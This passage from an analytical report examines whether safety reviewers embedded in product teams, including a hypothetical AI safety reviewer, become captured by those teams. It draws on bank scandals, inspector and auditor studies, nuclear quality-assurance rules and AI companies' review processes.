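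It is hard to tell how much the change helped. The directors' consultants tracked the share of new accounts that customers had funded with more than a trivial sum. That share fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, then recovered to over 95% by 2016. The recovery began around the time the bank first reduced its sales goals, and most of it came before the bank moved its risk staff. In its decision, the OCC disputed that overall misconduct had fallen between 2013 and 2016. The bank abolished the goals in October 2016, the same year as the first transfers, so later improvement could have come from either change.

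In June 2025 regulators lifted a cap on Wells Fargo's total assets, its heaviest penalty for the scandal. Wack (2026) reports in *Latest leadership shuffle shows Wells Fargo is in new phase* that Scott Powell, whom the chief executive had hired to help fix the bank's regulatory problems, will be its next chief risk officer. Neither event shows whether a risk officer working with the branches today would find it easier to object.

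### JPMorgan moves the solid line

Ina Drew ran JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Its traders in London dealt in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to pay their debts. In the first three months of 2012, they roughly tripled the face value of their positions, from $51 billion to $157 billion. The press nicknamed one of the traders the London Whale.

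Peter Weiland, the unit's head of market risk, testified at a March 2013 Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1*, 2013) that his solid reporting line had moved from Drew to the bank's chief risk officer in mid-2009. On paper, he was therefore more independent than Russ Anderson, and his position was closer to that of the embedded risk managers at JP Morgan Private Bank.

In January 2013, a task force of JPMorgan managers reported on the losses. It found that some of the unit's risk managers did not consider themselves independent enough of the business. They did not feel able to ask hard questions, criticise trading strategies or escalate their concerns effectively. The unit's risk committee seldom met, and its regular members all came from the unit. Although their formal reporting line had changed, the risk managers still worked alongside the same people every day and apparently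 still saw themselves as working for them.

### Limit breaches and a new risk model

The Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations counted more than 330 breaches of the unit's risk limits and advisory thresholds in the first four months of 2012, according to *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, Insider Monkey's digest of the subcommittee's report. The bank's systems reported these breaches to traders, risk staff and managers. The subcommittee found that they mostly ignored the breaches or ended them by raising the limit.

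By mid-April the unit had exceeded one limit for 71 days and was 1,074% over it. Insider Monkey quotes a description of this limit as "old and outdated", which may have been accurate. But if the unit's risk staff thought so, they could have set a better limit before the traders bought more. The unit had no limits on how much it could concentrate in one kind of investment.

Another limit applied to value at risk (VaR), which JPMorgan defined as the daily loss it expected to exceed on only 5% of trading days. In January 2012, the London positions helped push the whole bank over its VaR limit of $125 million for four days in a row. Senior executives temporarily raised the limit to $140 million, partly because the Chief Investment Office would soon have a new VaR model.

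The new model took effect at the end of the month. It put the unit's VaR for 27 January at $66 million, compared with $132 million under the old model. This brought the unit back within its limit without the traders selling anything. The Hill's *Senate report rips JPMorgan for skirting rules, disguising losses* describes this as a pattern in which traders who were constrained by a risk model pushed for a new one instead of changing their trades.

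The new model ran on spreadsheets into which staff copied data by hand, and one formula was wrong. It should have divided the change in a rate by the average of the old and new rates, but it divided by their sum. If a rate rose from 2 to 4, the correct result was 2 ÷ 3, or 67%, but the spreadsheet gave 2 ÷ 6, or 33%. Halving every change made the market look half as volatile as it was and lowered the estimate of risk. The analyst who built the model worked in the unit and had never built a VaR model before. A central group in the bank's risk function approved the model, and the task force thought pressure from the unit might have made the group hurry and overlook flaws.

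Then in February another measure estimated possible losses over a year at $6.3 billion. A key risk manager dismissed it as "garbage", according to ABI's *Senate Panel Says JPMorgan Misled Regulators and Investors*. The manager, Weiland, had some reason to suspect an error, because the figure was two to three times what he had seen before. The bank went on to lose about that much, but this doesn't prove he was careless, because a faulty measure can be right by luck.

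The bank adopted a VaR model that halved the apparent risk without noticing a basic error in it, while the unit's head of market risk dismissed a measure that raised the apparent risk. Psychologists find the same lopsided checking in people with a stake in a conclusion. But different people made the two decisions, and the reviewers who approved the VaR model worked outside the unit. If this was bias, it extended beyond the embedded staff.

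Drew, the head of the business, ordered the traders to stop on 23 March. JPMorgan withdrew the VaR model in May, after the losses became public.

### Inexperience, thin staffing and model error

JPMorgan's task force gave several explanations that do not require capture. The unit had long been short of risk staff, and some of those it had lacked the necessary skills. Irvin Goldman became the unit's chief risk officer in January 2012 with little risk management experience, and he was learning the job while the traders built their positions.

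Inexperience and thin staffing would explain warnings that nobody noticed or understood, but they are less convincing explanations when a system has reported hundreds of breaches and managers have repeatedly discussed them. Still, a small staff may see a warning and lack the time to work out whether it matters. Someone overwhelmed by alarms may come to treat them as routine, as NASA did with falling foam.

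The faulty spreadsheet can explain the low VaR figures but not the other breaches or the response to the $6.3 billion estimate. The unit's new methods for valuing its positions may also have falsely reassured risk staff. The Hill cites a bank spreadsheet from March that put the year's losses at $161 million under the new methods. Under the old methods, they would have been $593 million. An officer who saw the lower figure would have had less reason to object.

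These explanations can all be partly true, and some depend on one another. A unit that sees its risk managers as helpers rather than as a check may not hire enough of them, or enough experienced ones. The best evidence of something like capture is the task force's finding that some risk managers did not feel independent. But that finding describes how they felt towards the end, and nobody has published their earlier judgments of similar trades. Some may have seen the danger clearly and kept quiet because they thought nobody would act.

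### What changed with the reporting line?

At Wells Fargo, the risk officer restricted what senior managers and regulators learned. At JPMorgan, warnings circulated but did not stop the traders. One might expect this difference from the reporting lines. A risk officer who reports primarily to someone outside the business has less reason to hide bad news, but that reporting line doesn't give anyone the power, time or confidence to act on it.

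If Hanne's company moved her solid reporting line to the home function, she could report the 4% leak rate with less fear for her appraisal, but the launch reviewers might then decide that the 1% standard was out of date.

Two banks are too few to establish this pattern. They also differed in many other ways. One failure involved thousands of branch employees over years, and the other involved a few traders over months. Investigators chose both banks because something had gone badly wrong, so there are no comparable reports on risk officers who talked traders out of bad positions, whether or not those officers reported to the business line.

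### Stronger risk functions across many banks

Statistical studies can avoid this selection problem by including banks that did well. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli (2013) scored just over 70 large American bank holding companies from 1995 to 2010 on the strength and independence of their risk functions. A bank scored higher if it had a chief risk officer who was a senior executive, was among its five highest-paid staff and was well paid relative to the chief executive. The score also reflected how often the board's risk committee met and whether its members had banking experience.

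They measured a bank's risk of large losses by averaging its share returns on the worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about 12 days. Banks with higher scores before the financial crisis had lower risk, fewer bad loans, and better profits and share returns during it. Over the whole period, a higher score in one year went with lower risk and a higher return on assets in the next.

The timing makes it less likely that banks strengthened their risk functions in response to a bad year. It doesn't rule out a common cause, because a cautious chief executive may both pay a risk officer well and avoid dangerous loans. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes the effect of fixed differences between banks. But a new chief executive who changes the bank's attitude to risk and its risk staff in the same year would still produce a misleading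 correlation.

Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid (2012) found that during the 2007–2008 crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board had better share returns and returns on equity than banks where the officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. The reporting line may not explain the gap, since boards that want to hear from a risk officer may differ in other ways from boards that don't.

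Both studies are about the person at the top of the risk function. They did not measure where the other risk staff sat, who appraised them or how long they had worked with the same traders. A bank can have a well-paid chief risk officer and an active board committee while the risk managers in one unit feel unable to question that unit's trades. An average across whole banks also cannot separate the effect of embedding from that of a strong central function, because a bank may have both. To study embedding, researchers would need to compare risk staff within a bank, ideally when it moves some of them into business lines and leaves others where they were.

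## How can capture be told apart from learning?

The bank studies compared whole risk functions, but a company that suspects a host team of capturing one reviewer has to judge a single person's change of mind. Suppose Hanne stays with her team for two years and five launches. She raises ten objections to the first version of the assistant and only four to the fifth. The team may have captured her, she may have learned that six of her old worries were unfounded, or she may have helped the engineers build an assistant with fewer faults. Each explanation fits the same drop in objections, so the company can't tell from the count alone whether the team has captured her.

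### A second reviewer and a record of harms

The company could ask Idris, a colleague in the home function who has never worked with the team, to review the same test results without seeing Hanne's lists. Suppose he also raises ten objections to the first version, so he and Hanne started out about equally strict. He then reviews the fifth version. For six months after it launches, the company records any harm caused by a problem that Idris raised and Hanne did not.

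| What happened | Hanne's objections | Idris's objections | Harms from problems only Idris raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team captured Hanne | 4 | 10 | 3 |
| Hanne learned which worries were unfounded | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Hanne helped the team build a better assistant | 4 | 4 | 0 |

If the assistant is better, an outsider like Idris will also find less to object to. If he still raises ten objections, either Hanne has stopped seeing real dangers or he doesn't yet know what she knows. We can tell which by looking at the harms that occur, but not from his list alone.

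They settle it slowly, though. Suppose all six of his extra concerns are real, but each has a 20% chance of causing a harm that anyone notices within six months. The chance of a clean record is then 0.8⁶, or 26%. Someone who thought capture and learning equally likely, and expected no harms if Hanne had learned, should still put the chance of capture at about 21% after one clean launch. After three such launches, with 18 extra concerns in total, it falls to about 2%.

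Using the harm record also raises an ethical problem, because it is most informative if the company ignores Idris's concerns, and no company should leave a serious danger in place to find out whether an employee is biased. The company could instead fix the serious problems and try to reproduce them in a test copy of the old version, which gives weaker evidence but hurts nobody.

Real cases will often involve both learning and capture. If Idris raises eight objections to the fifth version, and a problem described in one of the four that Hanne left out causes harm, then the product has probably improved and Hanne has probably learned something, but she may also have become a little too lenient.

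### Inspectors who return to the same site

Nobody has published a test that distinguishes capture from learning in AI safety staff. The closest field data come from inspectors who visit the same site more than once. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied auditors who check working conditions in factories for the brands that buy from them. It used one large auditing firm's records of 16,795 audits at 5,819 factories in 66 countries from 2004 to 2009. When an audit team included someone who had audited the factory before, it reported 4% fewer violations, about 6.2 instead of the average 6.5.

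Violations also fell with each successive audit, even after controlling for returning auditors. Factories had 0.9 fewer violations in their second audit than in their first, 2.2 fewer in their third and 2.8 fewer in their fourth. If the same auditor did all four audits, violations would fall by about three. An observer might blame familiarity for the whole drop, when it accounted for roughly a tenth. The rest could be real improvement, although factories may also have become better at hiding violations.

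Short and colleagues compared each factory with itself over time. The firm assigned auditors mainly by language and availability, so it probably wasn't sending returning auditors to the factories that were improving fastest. But the researchers could not tell why returning auditors reported less. The auditors may have grown friendly with the managers, or gone back to the areas where they had found problems last time and missed new ones elsewhere. There was no record of later harm to workers that could show whether the unreported violations mattered.

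Auditors with more years at the firm reported more violations, though each extra year added less. Experience of the job therefore had the opposite effect from familiarity with one factory. Hanne's two years of safety work should help her find problems, but two years with the same engineers may make her report fewer. A company that tracks only her total length of service could not separate these two effects.

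Returning inspectors may also pay less attention. *A Tale of Repetition* (Jin and Lee, 2018), a study of Florida restaurant inspections, found that a new inspector reported 13–18% more violations than the previous inspector had on a second visit, after adjusting for differences in inspectors' strictness. Jin and Lee think the likely reason is that inspectors look harder the first time. An inspector who pays less attention can benefit the owner without having taken the owner's side.

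*Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?* (Ball, Siemsen and Shah, 2017) came closer to the test with Idris because it used a record of what went wrong afterwards. It studied medical device plants, which the US Food and Drug Administration inspects and grades. INFORMS's *Medical device recall rates linked to frequency of FDA inspector rotations* (2017) summarises the results, which cover 4,767 inspections and 2,863 recalls from 2,244 plants over seven years. An inspection grade strongly predicted later recalls only if the investigator had never inspected that plant before. The risk of a recall was 21% higher after an investigator's second visit and 57% higher after the third.

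Returning investigators were about as likely as new ones to give the harshest grade, according to the online appendix to *Do Plant Inspections Predict Future Quality?*, so counting harsh grades would not have revealed a problem. But a good grade from a returning investigator was weaker evidence that the plant's devices were safe than one from a new investigator.

The appendix gives some reason to doubt that the agency sent the same investigators back to its most troublesome plants, which would have produced more recalls without any fault in the inspections. Neither a plant's previous grade nor its recent recalls predicted how often the same investigator returned, and the link between repeat visits and recalls also held among routine inspections alone. The extra risk appeared when an investigator made consecutive visits, but not when someone else had inspected the plant in between. The figure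 for third visits is less certain than that for second visits because the data include only 171 third visits.

These results fit capture better than learning, since an investigator who had learned about a plant should have graded it more accurately. Shah, quoted in Medical Xpress' *A fresh set of eyes* (2017), saw a risk in the agency's efforts to work more collaboratively with manufacturers. Siemsen suggested another explanation, that a plant may relax its own standards once it knows its investigator. Hanne's engineers could do the same by working only on the faults they know she tests for. Her approval would then be weaker evidence that the product is safe, even if her judgment hadn't changed.

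### Auditors who do as well or better over time

Much of the evidence on the other side comes from financial auditing. The partner who leads the audit of a listed American company must hand over to another partner after five years. Gipper, Hail and Leuz (2017), in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation*, used confidential data from the auditors' regulator on more than 17,900 yearly audits of 3,333 clients of six large firms between 2008 and 2014. On average, they found no evidence that audit quality declined over a partner's five years, and little sign that it improved when a new partner took over.

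The study had enough data to detect quite small changes. For example, it could have detected a drift of 0.07% of a client's total assets per year in the size of the client's accruals, which are accounting entries that depend partly on managers' estimates. Partners also spent fewer hours on a client as the years passed while quality held steady, as one would expect if they were learning.

The one exception was that clients announced corrections to their past accounts more often in the two years after a change of partner, perhaps because the new partner noticed what the predecessor had missed. Firms also seem to have replaced some partners early after poor audits, which would make the remaining long-serving partners look better. Gipper and colleagues suggest that five years may be too short for quality to decline much, or that American oversight is strict enough to prevent it. Earlier studies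 of audit partners had variously found that quality fell with tenure, rose with it, or rose and then fell.

Newcomers can be worse at the job. *Audit Firm Tenure, Non‐Audit Services, and Internal Assessments of Audit Quality* (Bell, Causholli and Knechel, 2015) used one large accounting firm's own assessments of its audits. First-year audits scored lower, and quality improved soon after. For private clients, it declined again when the firm had kept the client for a very long time. For clients registered with the American securities regulator, however, the chance of a high-quality audit was greatest at very long tenure. One possible reason is that outsiders look harder at those clients' accounts, so a lenient auditor is more likely to get caught.

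That study measured how long the audit firm had kept the client, and the individual auditors may have changed many times. Personal ties may matter more. *An examination of the influence of mutual CFO/audit firm tenure* (2021) found that audit quality was lower the longer an audit firm had worked with the same chief financial officer at the client.

Hanne's two years with the team are therefore weak evidence of capture by themselves. Idris's extra objections are also weak evidence, because some may be a newcomer's mistakes. The inspectors and auditors in these studies also left between visits. Someone who sits with the same engineers every day might be captured more than they were, or might learn much more.

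### What an AI developer could measure

A developer could start by recording each reviewer's objections alongside their time in the host team. It should track each reviewer separately, because the average falls when the strictest reviewers leave, even if no one has changed. It should also have someone outside the team rate how serious each objection is, since a reviewer who wants to look independent can split one complaint into three or add trivial ones.

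Most companies have too few embedded staff for small effects to show up. If a company compared 40 launch reviews by newcomers with 40 by long-serving staff, with about 6.5 objections per review, the two averages could easily differ by 0.6 by chance alone. That is twice the effect that Short and colleagues found in thousands of audits.

The share of objections that reviewers escalate is easy to collect but hard to interpret. If it drops to zero, the team may be fixing everything promptly, or the reviewers may have given up. The company should count only unresolved objections, but the measure then depends on who decides that an objection is resolved. Hanne's 4% leak rate became "acceptable with monitoring", which closed the matter without fixing the leaks.

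The closest substitute for the test with Idris is to compare the embedded reviewer's conclusions with those of outside evaluators who examined the same model. Both sides should write down their conclusions before seeing the other's, or the second to report may follow the first. A company could still manipulate the comparison by hiring a lenient evaluator or by giving a strict one three days and poor access. Outsiders may also share the insiders' blind spots. The direction of the disagreements matters most. A reviewer who is only uncertain should be stricter than the outsiders about as often as she is more lenient, while a captured one should nearly always be more lenient.

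The same reasoning applies to changes in tests and thresholds shortly before a launch. The company could log each change with its date, its stated reason and the result before and after. Hanne's 100 dropped messages would be one entry. Late changes can be innocent, because people often find a test's faults when they run it before a launch. But if each change were as likely to hurt a product's score as to help it, there would be only about a 1% chance that nine or more out of ten helped. A team that knows about the log can avoid having changes to record by setting an easy threshold at the start, so somebody also has to check the original standards.

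Finally, the company could compare the later appraisals and promotions of people who objected to a launch with those of people who didn't. This measures pressure, which can exist without capture. A low rating after an objection might also reflect poor work elsewhere, and a manager can punish an objector with a worse assignment despite a good rating, as some of Boeing's unit members described. If everyone is too afraid to object, the comparison will show no penalty at all. In a small team, the figures would also reveal individuals' ratings, so only a few people should see them.

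Adding these measures up into a single capture score would be a mistake. The Australian nursing home study, *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with its problems and lacking toughness were distinct. Former senior managers from the industry tended to be less tough, but an earlier job there did not predict identification or sympathy. A reviewer can score well on one measure and badly on another. If the company rewards good scores, it will also give staff another target to pursue in place of safety.

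### Is the accusation unfalsifiable?

A critic could say that Hanne agrees with the engineers because they have captured her, and that her denial proves how thoroughly they did it. Nothing she could say would then count in her favour. An engineer could likewise say that Idris objects because the home function has captured him.

Scholars of regulation face this problem too. Officials may agree with an industry because its interests and the public's coincide on that question. Carpenter and Moss quote the economist Roger Noll's warning about "the lurking danger of tautology", since anyone who looks for a winner from a regulation will find one. Engstrom (2013) calls capture a "much-abused" idea and points out that any claim of capture depends on a difficult counterfactual, because it assumes a view of what the public interest required. The summary of Carpenter and Moss (2013), in *Detecting and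 Measuring Capture*, describes the field's standards of evidence as "rather low".

The objection is right about loose uses of "capture", but an accuser can make a claim that could turn out to be false. Carpenter and Moss ask for an account of the public interest that could be proved wrong. Hanne's accuser could do something similar by stating in advance what result would clear her. For instance, the accuser might agree that she was right to drop the 100 messages if fewer than one in 1,000 real attacks on the launched assistant resemble them. An accuser who can't name any such result isn't making a claim that evidence could test.

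Anyone who alleges capture should show what a reviewer without ties to the team concluded from the same results, and find the same leniency in several decisions. It also helps to know whether each change of mind came just after new evidence or only reassurance from the engineers.

Few cases would meet this standard. Carpenter and Moss think the strongest American example is probably the board that once regulated airlines, and they have doubts about the evidence even there. They compare a merely plausible case of capture to a murder in which neighbours had heard the victim arguing with his son, which is reason for detectives to question the son but not for a court to convict him.

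A company can likewise act on a suspicion without concluding that Hanne has been captured. A lopsided log of test changes is reason enough to have Idris review the next launch, which takes a few days of his time and involves no accusation. Marking down her appraisal would require much stronger evidence. If the company treats every withdrawn objection as a sign of capture, reviewers will stop withdrawing objections, even those the engineers have shown to be wrong.

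## Which arrangements keep embedded staff independent?

To keep Hanne beside the engineers without losing her as a check on them, her company could change who appraises her and who pays for her tests, limit how long she stays, give her someone to appeal to, let her delay a launch, or have somebody else review her results. These changes counter different forms of capture. Nobody has tested them on AI safety staff, so most of the evidence comes from nuclear plants, armies, company accounts and the inspections and audits described earlier.

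### Appraisal by the home function

Moving Hanne's solid reporting line to the home function would address fear and exchange. The engineers could still comment on the accuracy of her work, but the head of the host team would no longer use their comments to rate her.

The Gujarat pollution experiment supports this kind of change, but a new reporting line alone may achieve much less. At Boeing, some engineers' old supervisors kept their influence after the reorganisation, and JPMorgan's risk managers still didn't feel independent of the business.

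A manager who rarely sees Hanne at work may also judge her by things like the number of objections she files. That would give her a reason to file trivial objections and neglect the kind of lunchtime advice that led to the confirmation step.

### The nuclear rule on cost and schedule

Since 1970, American nuclear plants have followed a written rule on the independence of quality assurance staff, who check that other people have done safety-related work correctly. The rule is Criterion I of Appendix B to the federal regulations on nuclear reactors (10 CFR 50). As quoted in slides from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC, 2009), it requires that quality staff have enough authority and organisational freedom to identify problems, recommend or provide solutions, and verify that the solutions have been carried out. They must report to a level of management that gives them this freedom, including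 "sufficient independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

The rule therefore lets quality staff care about deadlines until a deadline conflicts with safety. It also lets the company choose its own organisation chart, as long as the staff have the required freedom and direct access to the managers they need. Under this rule, Hanne could sit with her host team, but she could not depend on a manager who puts the launch date ahead of her findings. She would also have the authority to check that the confirmation step still worked in the final version.

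The regulations on storing spent nuclear fuel, published in the eCFR, contain almost the same rule. An industry standard quoted by EFCOG, a group of contractors to the US Department of Energy, goes further. Under it, quality staff must be free to ensure that work on a faulty item, or use of it, stays under control until someone has properly dealt with the fault.

Some nuclear construction projects went badly wrong even though Appendix B applied to them. In 1984 the commission gave Congress a study of these and other projects. The study's main conclusion was that the utilities' managers had failed to control their projects. A rule that gives a quality inspector the right to object can't make her managers competent or interested in her objections.

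### A budget the host team doesn't control

With a separate budget for computing power, Hanne doesn't depend on the host team to run her tests. If the team supplies the computing power, it can shrink her tests without disagreeing with her, by telling her that the machines are busy until Thursday. She might then also trade favours with the people who run the machines, or avoid annoying them.

Software engineers divide a checking team's independence into three parts: technical, managerial and financial. The National Academies, which advise the US government on science and engineering, use the same division and define independence as freedom to work without interference or restraint. They warn that tight deadlines and budgets can lead managers to cut independent checking, even though large changes close to a deadline need more of it.

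IEEE 1012 sets out requirements for technical, managerial and financial independence. The current edition, IEEE (2025), covers systems, software and hardware, but the definitions date from earlier editions. Checkers are technically independent if they had no part in building the system, form their own understanding of it and, where possible, use their own tools. They are managerially independent if they choose what to test, how and when, and report their findings without the developers' approval. They are financially independent if someone outside the development team controls their budget, so that nobody can divert the money halfway through a test.

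The 2004 edition, IEEE (2004), also grades five ways of organising the work:

| Form of checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Full | Full | Full |
| Modified | Full | Qualified | Full |
| Integrated | Qualified | Full | Full |
| Internal | Qualified | Qualified | Qualified |
| Embedded | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

"Embedded" checkers in this table come from the developer's own organisation and mostly confirm that colleagues have followed procedures. Hanne does somewhat better because she runs her own tests. Her company should probably aim for the "integrated" form, in which checkers work alongside the developers and give them quick feedback but have separate managers and budgets. The standard allows for some loss of technical independence when checkers work this closely with developers. Hanne lost her technical independence when she relied on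 the engineers to tell her which attacks were realistic, and a separate budget would not have restored it.

The evidence for these distinctions is mostly engineering experience. Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, call checking without independence "a recipe for failure", but this is an argument, not a measurement. Investigators of the loss of the shuttle Columbia blamed safety staff's reliance on the programme's money, among several other causes. Separate budgets can cost more because the home function may have to buy tools that the host team already owns.

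### Rotation and the nuclear plants' resident inspectors

Rotation addresses conversion by ending Hanne's posting before she adopts the team's view as her own. It also limits exchange, because neither side can count on favours far in the future.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has long rotated its resident inspectors, who work at a nuclear plant every day but remain the commission's employees. An operating site normally has at least two, and they report to a regional office. The commission has limited inspectors to seven years at one site, and its managers visit to check that they are still objective.

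Inspectors on site can still miss serious problems. In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining. Resident inspectors had known of some warning signs, such as filters that kept clogging, but had not traced them to the cause. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had also let the plant run about seven weeks past the date its staff had wanted for an inspection. Its inspector general concluded that the cost to the plant's owner had strongly influenced that decision. Officials at headquarters made the decision, so rotating the resident inspectors would not have changed it.

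One accident can't show whether the seven-year limit works, and no one seems to have compared plants with different limits. Evidence from other fields is mixed. Inspectors' grades for medical device plants predicted future recalls less well by the second visit, but audit partners' work did not measurably decline over five years. Seven years would be too long for an AI company in any case, since ChatGPT is only four years old and Hanne's team had five launches in two years.

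A short posting leaves less time to use what the embedded person learns. If Hanne needs four months to understand the assistant, she spends a third of a one-year posting learning, but only a sixth of a two-year one. The company could offset some of this loss at the handover by asking her successor to judge the latest test results before meeting the team. It could also have someone else review every other launch during her posting, since the extra risk among the device inspectors appeared only after consecutive visits by the same person.

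### Escalation and the military's lawyers

A protected escalation route addresses fear. It should name a person outside the host team whom Hanne can go to, set a deadline for that person to answer, and require them to give a written reason if they overrule her.

But Hanne still has to decide to use the route, and her colleagues will know if she does. The company could remove that decision by automatically sending every result above a written standard to the launch reviewers, along with the original 300 messages. The engineers could not blame her for reporting the 4%, and she could not do them a favour by leaving it out. But the reviewers would have to read many reports about trivial failures.

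American military lawyers, called judge advocates, have this kind of route and also work very closely with commanders every day. They advise on questions such as whether an attack would be lawful, and in war they often live and work with the unit. They belong to a legal corps with its own senior officers. American law entitles a commander's chief legal adviser to communicate directly with the legal adviser of a higher command or with the service's top lawyer. Since 2004 it has also forbidden Defense Department officials to interfere with judge advocates' independent legal advice to commanders.

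For *Military Lawyers on the Battlefield* (2010), Laura Dickinson interviewed judge advocates who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan. She argued that people in such jobs are more effective if they work among the staff they advise, are committed to the values behind the rules, belong to an independent hierarchy, and can reward compliance or penalize noncompliance. In her account, closeness helps because a commander who trusts a lawyer asks for advice before deciding. Belonging to a separate profession reminds the lawyers of their duty beyond the unit, much as Bauer's auditors became less lenient when reminded of their profession.

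Dickinson's evidence comes from a small number of lawyers describing their own work. A lawyer who had come to see every target as the commander did might also have reported an excellent relationship. Her interviews make it plausible that closeness and independence can coexist, but they don't show how often this happens.

An independent hierarchy also depends on the job security of the people at the top. In February 2025 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, removed the top uniformed lawyers of the Army and the Air Force. A junior lawyer's right to appeal to whoever holds those posts is worth less if that person expects to be fired for supporting an unwelcome opinion. Hanne would have the same problem if her company's chief executive could dismiss the head of the home function for delaying a launch.

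### Authority to stop a launch

If Hanne could refuse a launch, the host team would have a reason to fix the leaks before asking her to approve it. Landier and colleagues showed with a model that this works only while her own rewards don't favour the ambitious launch. The power to refuse makes an honest objection harder to ignore, so it helps most with resignation. It doesn't help with conversion, because a reviewer who sincerely thinks 1.5% is safe will never use it.

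A temporary hold may suit an embedded engineer better than a veto. It would stop the launch until someone outside the team had decided the matter in writing, and the engineer wouldn't have to defend the whole delay alone. The engineer might still use the hold too often, or the team might start bargaining over every test, but an unjustified hold would delay the product by days rather than stop it altogether.

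At OpenAI, the Safety and Security Committee of the nonprofit's board can require changes to a model or halt its release. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign concerned with OpenAI's nonprofit mission, cites court testimony in which the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, recalled "two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models" and other occasions when the committee asked for more data. But the committee is far above any embedded engineer in the organization, and it can act on a leak rate only if somebody reports it honestly.

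### A second review from outside the team

A second review like Idris's is the most likely of these arrangements to reveal a conversion that has already happened. It takes little effort and works best if he chooses some tests himself instead of only rereading Hanne's results.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) shows what such a comparison can add. It agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models as of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A company can be right about the danger and still be too slow to admit that it has crossed its own threshold. With Hanne's 1.5%, whether the assistant is dangerous and whether it has met the standard are likewise separate questions.

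One disagreement doesn't show that anyone had captured Anthropic's staff. The evidence may have been ambiguous, and METR may have been wrong.

### When a stronger duty to headquarters backfires

The experience of business-unit controllers is a reason for caution about simply strengthening Hanne's duty to the home function. A controller handles the accounts of one division of a company, helps its managers make decisions, and makes sure headquarters receives honest figures. When figures are unreliable, the usual advice is to strengthen the controller's duty to headquarters.

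Victor Maas and Michal Matějka (2009) tested this advice in *Balancing the Dual Responsibilities of Business Unit Controllers*, using interviews and a survey. Controllers with a stronger duty to headquarters reported more role conflict, meaning different people expected incompatible things of them. More role conflict was associated with more misreporting.

A likely reason is that controllers still needed the local managers every day. If those managers see the controller as headquarters' spy, they may explain less, invite her to fewer meetings and become harder to work with. She then has to satisfy two groups with less information, and may let a doubtful figure through to avoid conflict. Another possible explanation, which a survey taken at one time can't rule out, is that companies strengthen the duty to headquarters in divisions that already misreport.

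Some invented figures illustrate the trade-off. When the host team appraises Hanne, she learns of 90% of serious problems but reports only half of those, so the launch reviewers hear of 45%. When her home function appraises her instead, she reports 90% of the problems she knows about, but the engineers tell her less, so she learns of only 60%. The reviewers then hear of 54%, a modest gain. If the engineers became so guarded that she learned of fewer than half, the reviewers would hear of fewer problems than when the host team appraised her.

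To keep embedded safety staff independent, the company has to protect their access to information as well as their pay. It could give them the right to attend design meetings and read test records directly, so that they don't depend on the engineers' goodwill. They would probably still hear less from engineers over lunch, since nobody can compel an engineer to be candid.

### OpenAI's staged reviews and safety cases

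OpenAI's recent changes concern the timing and content of safety reviews more than the careers of the reviewers. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November 2026, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by its own staff, and release to outsiders. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a model must pass a review of its behaviour and safeguards before moving to the next stage. The Safety Advisory Group may check decisions at each stage, and the board's committee oversees them.

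Staged reviews could help someone like Hanne because people outside the team would see her results before the launch review. The team would also lose less from a delay at an early stage, before it had announced a date. But by the last stage, a reviewer who has attended every one with the same engineers may feel committed to her earlier approvals, as the imaginary auditor did in the account of moral seduction.

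日本時事新聞 reports that any OpenAI employee can propose an incident for public disclosure, and that the Safety Advisory Group settles disagreements about whether to publish. This gives embedded staff a way to escalate beyond their host team, but not outside the company. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* describes the group as composed of company leaders.

OpenAI is also working on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star", because AI is harder to analyse rigorously than an aircraft or a nuclear plant.

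A safety case makes the team show that its product is safe, whereas the engineers worried about Columbia's wing had to show that it was unsafe. Requiring one could spare Hanne from having to prove that each of her 100 dropped messages was realistic. But a team that already believes its product is safe can write a safety case to confirm that belief. In 2006, a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review (2009) found that the people preparing its safety case had assumed all along that the aircraft was safe, and that the independent adviser had failed to do its job properly.

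### The European code of practice

The European Union's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) deals more directly with incentives. It is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed it, while Meta declined. Its safety and security chapter asks developers of the most advanced models to assign people responsibility for managing severe risks and give them enough staff, money, information and computing power.

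Under the code, signatories should also promote a healthy attitude to risk, for example by giving staff who assess severe risks suitable incentives and enough independence to judge those risks without bias. This covers much of what Hanne needs, but it doesn't define "enough". A company could move her appraisal to the home function or merely tell her host manager to be fair, and call either sufficient. The nuclear rule is more specific because it names cost and schedule as the pressures staff need protection from.

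The code counts it as a sign of a healthy attitude when staff say in anonymous surveys that they feel comfortable raising concerns. Such a survey can detect fear, as Boeing's did, but it can't detect whether staff have adopted the product team's views.

### Evaluators inside the companies

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the same access as employees. In November he proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that legislation should include them alongside risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI that improves itself, and slower development. These evaluators work for another organisation, so they are not embedded staff in Hanne's sense. But they work among the people they assess and could come to share those people's views, much as embedded staff can.

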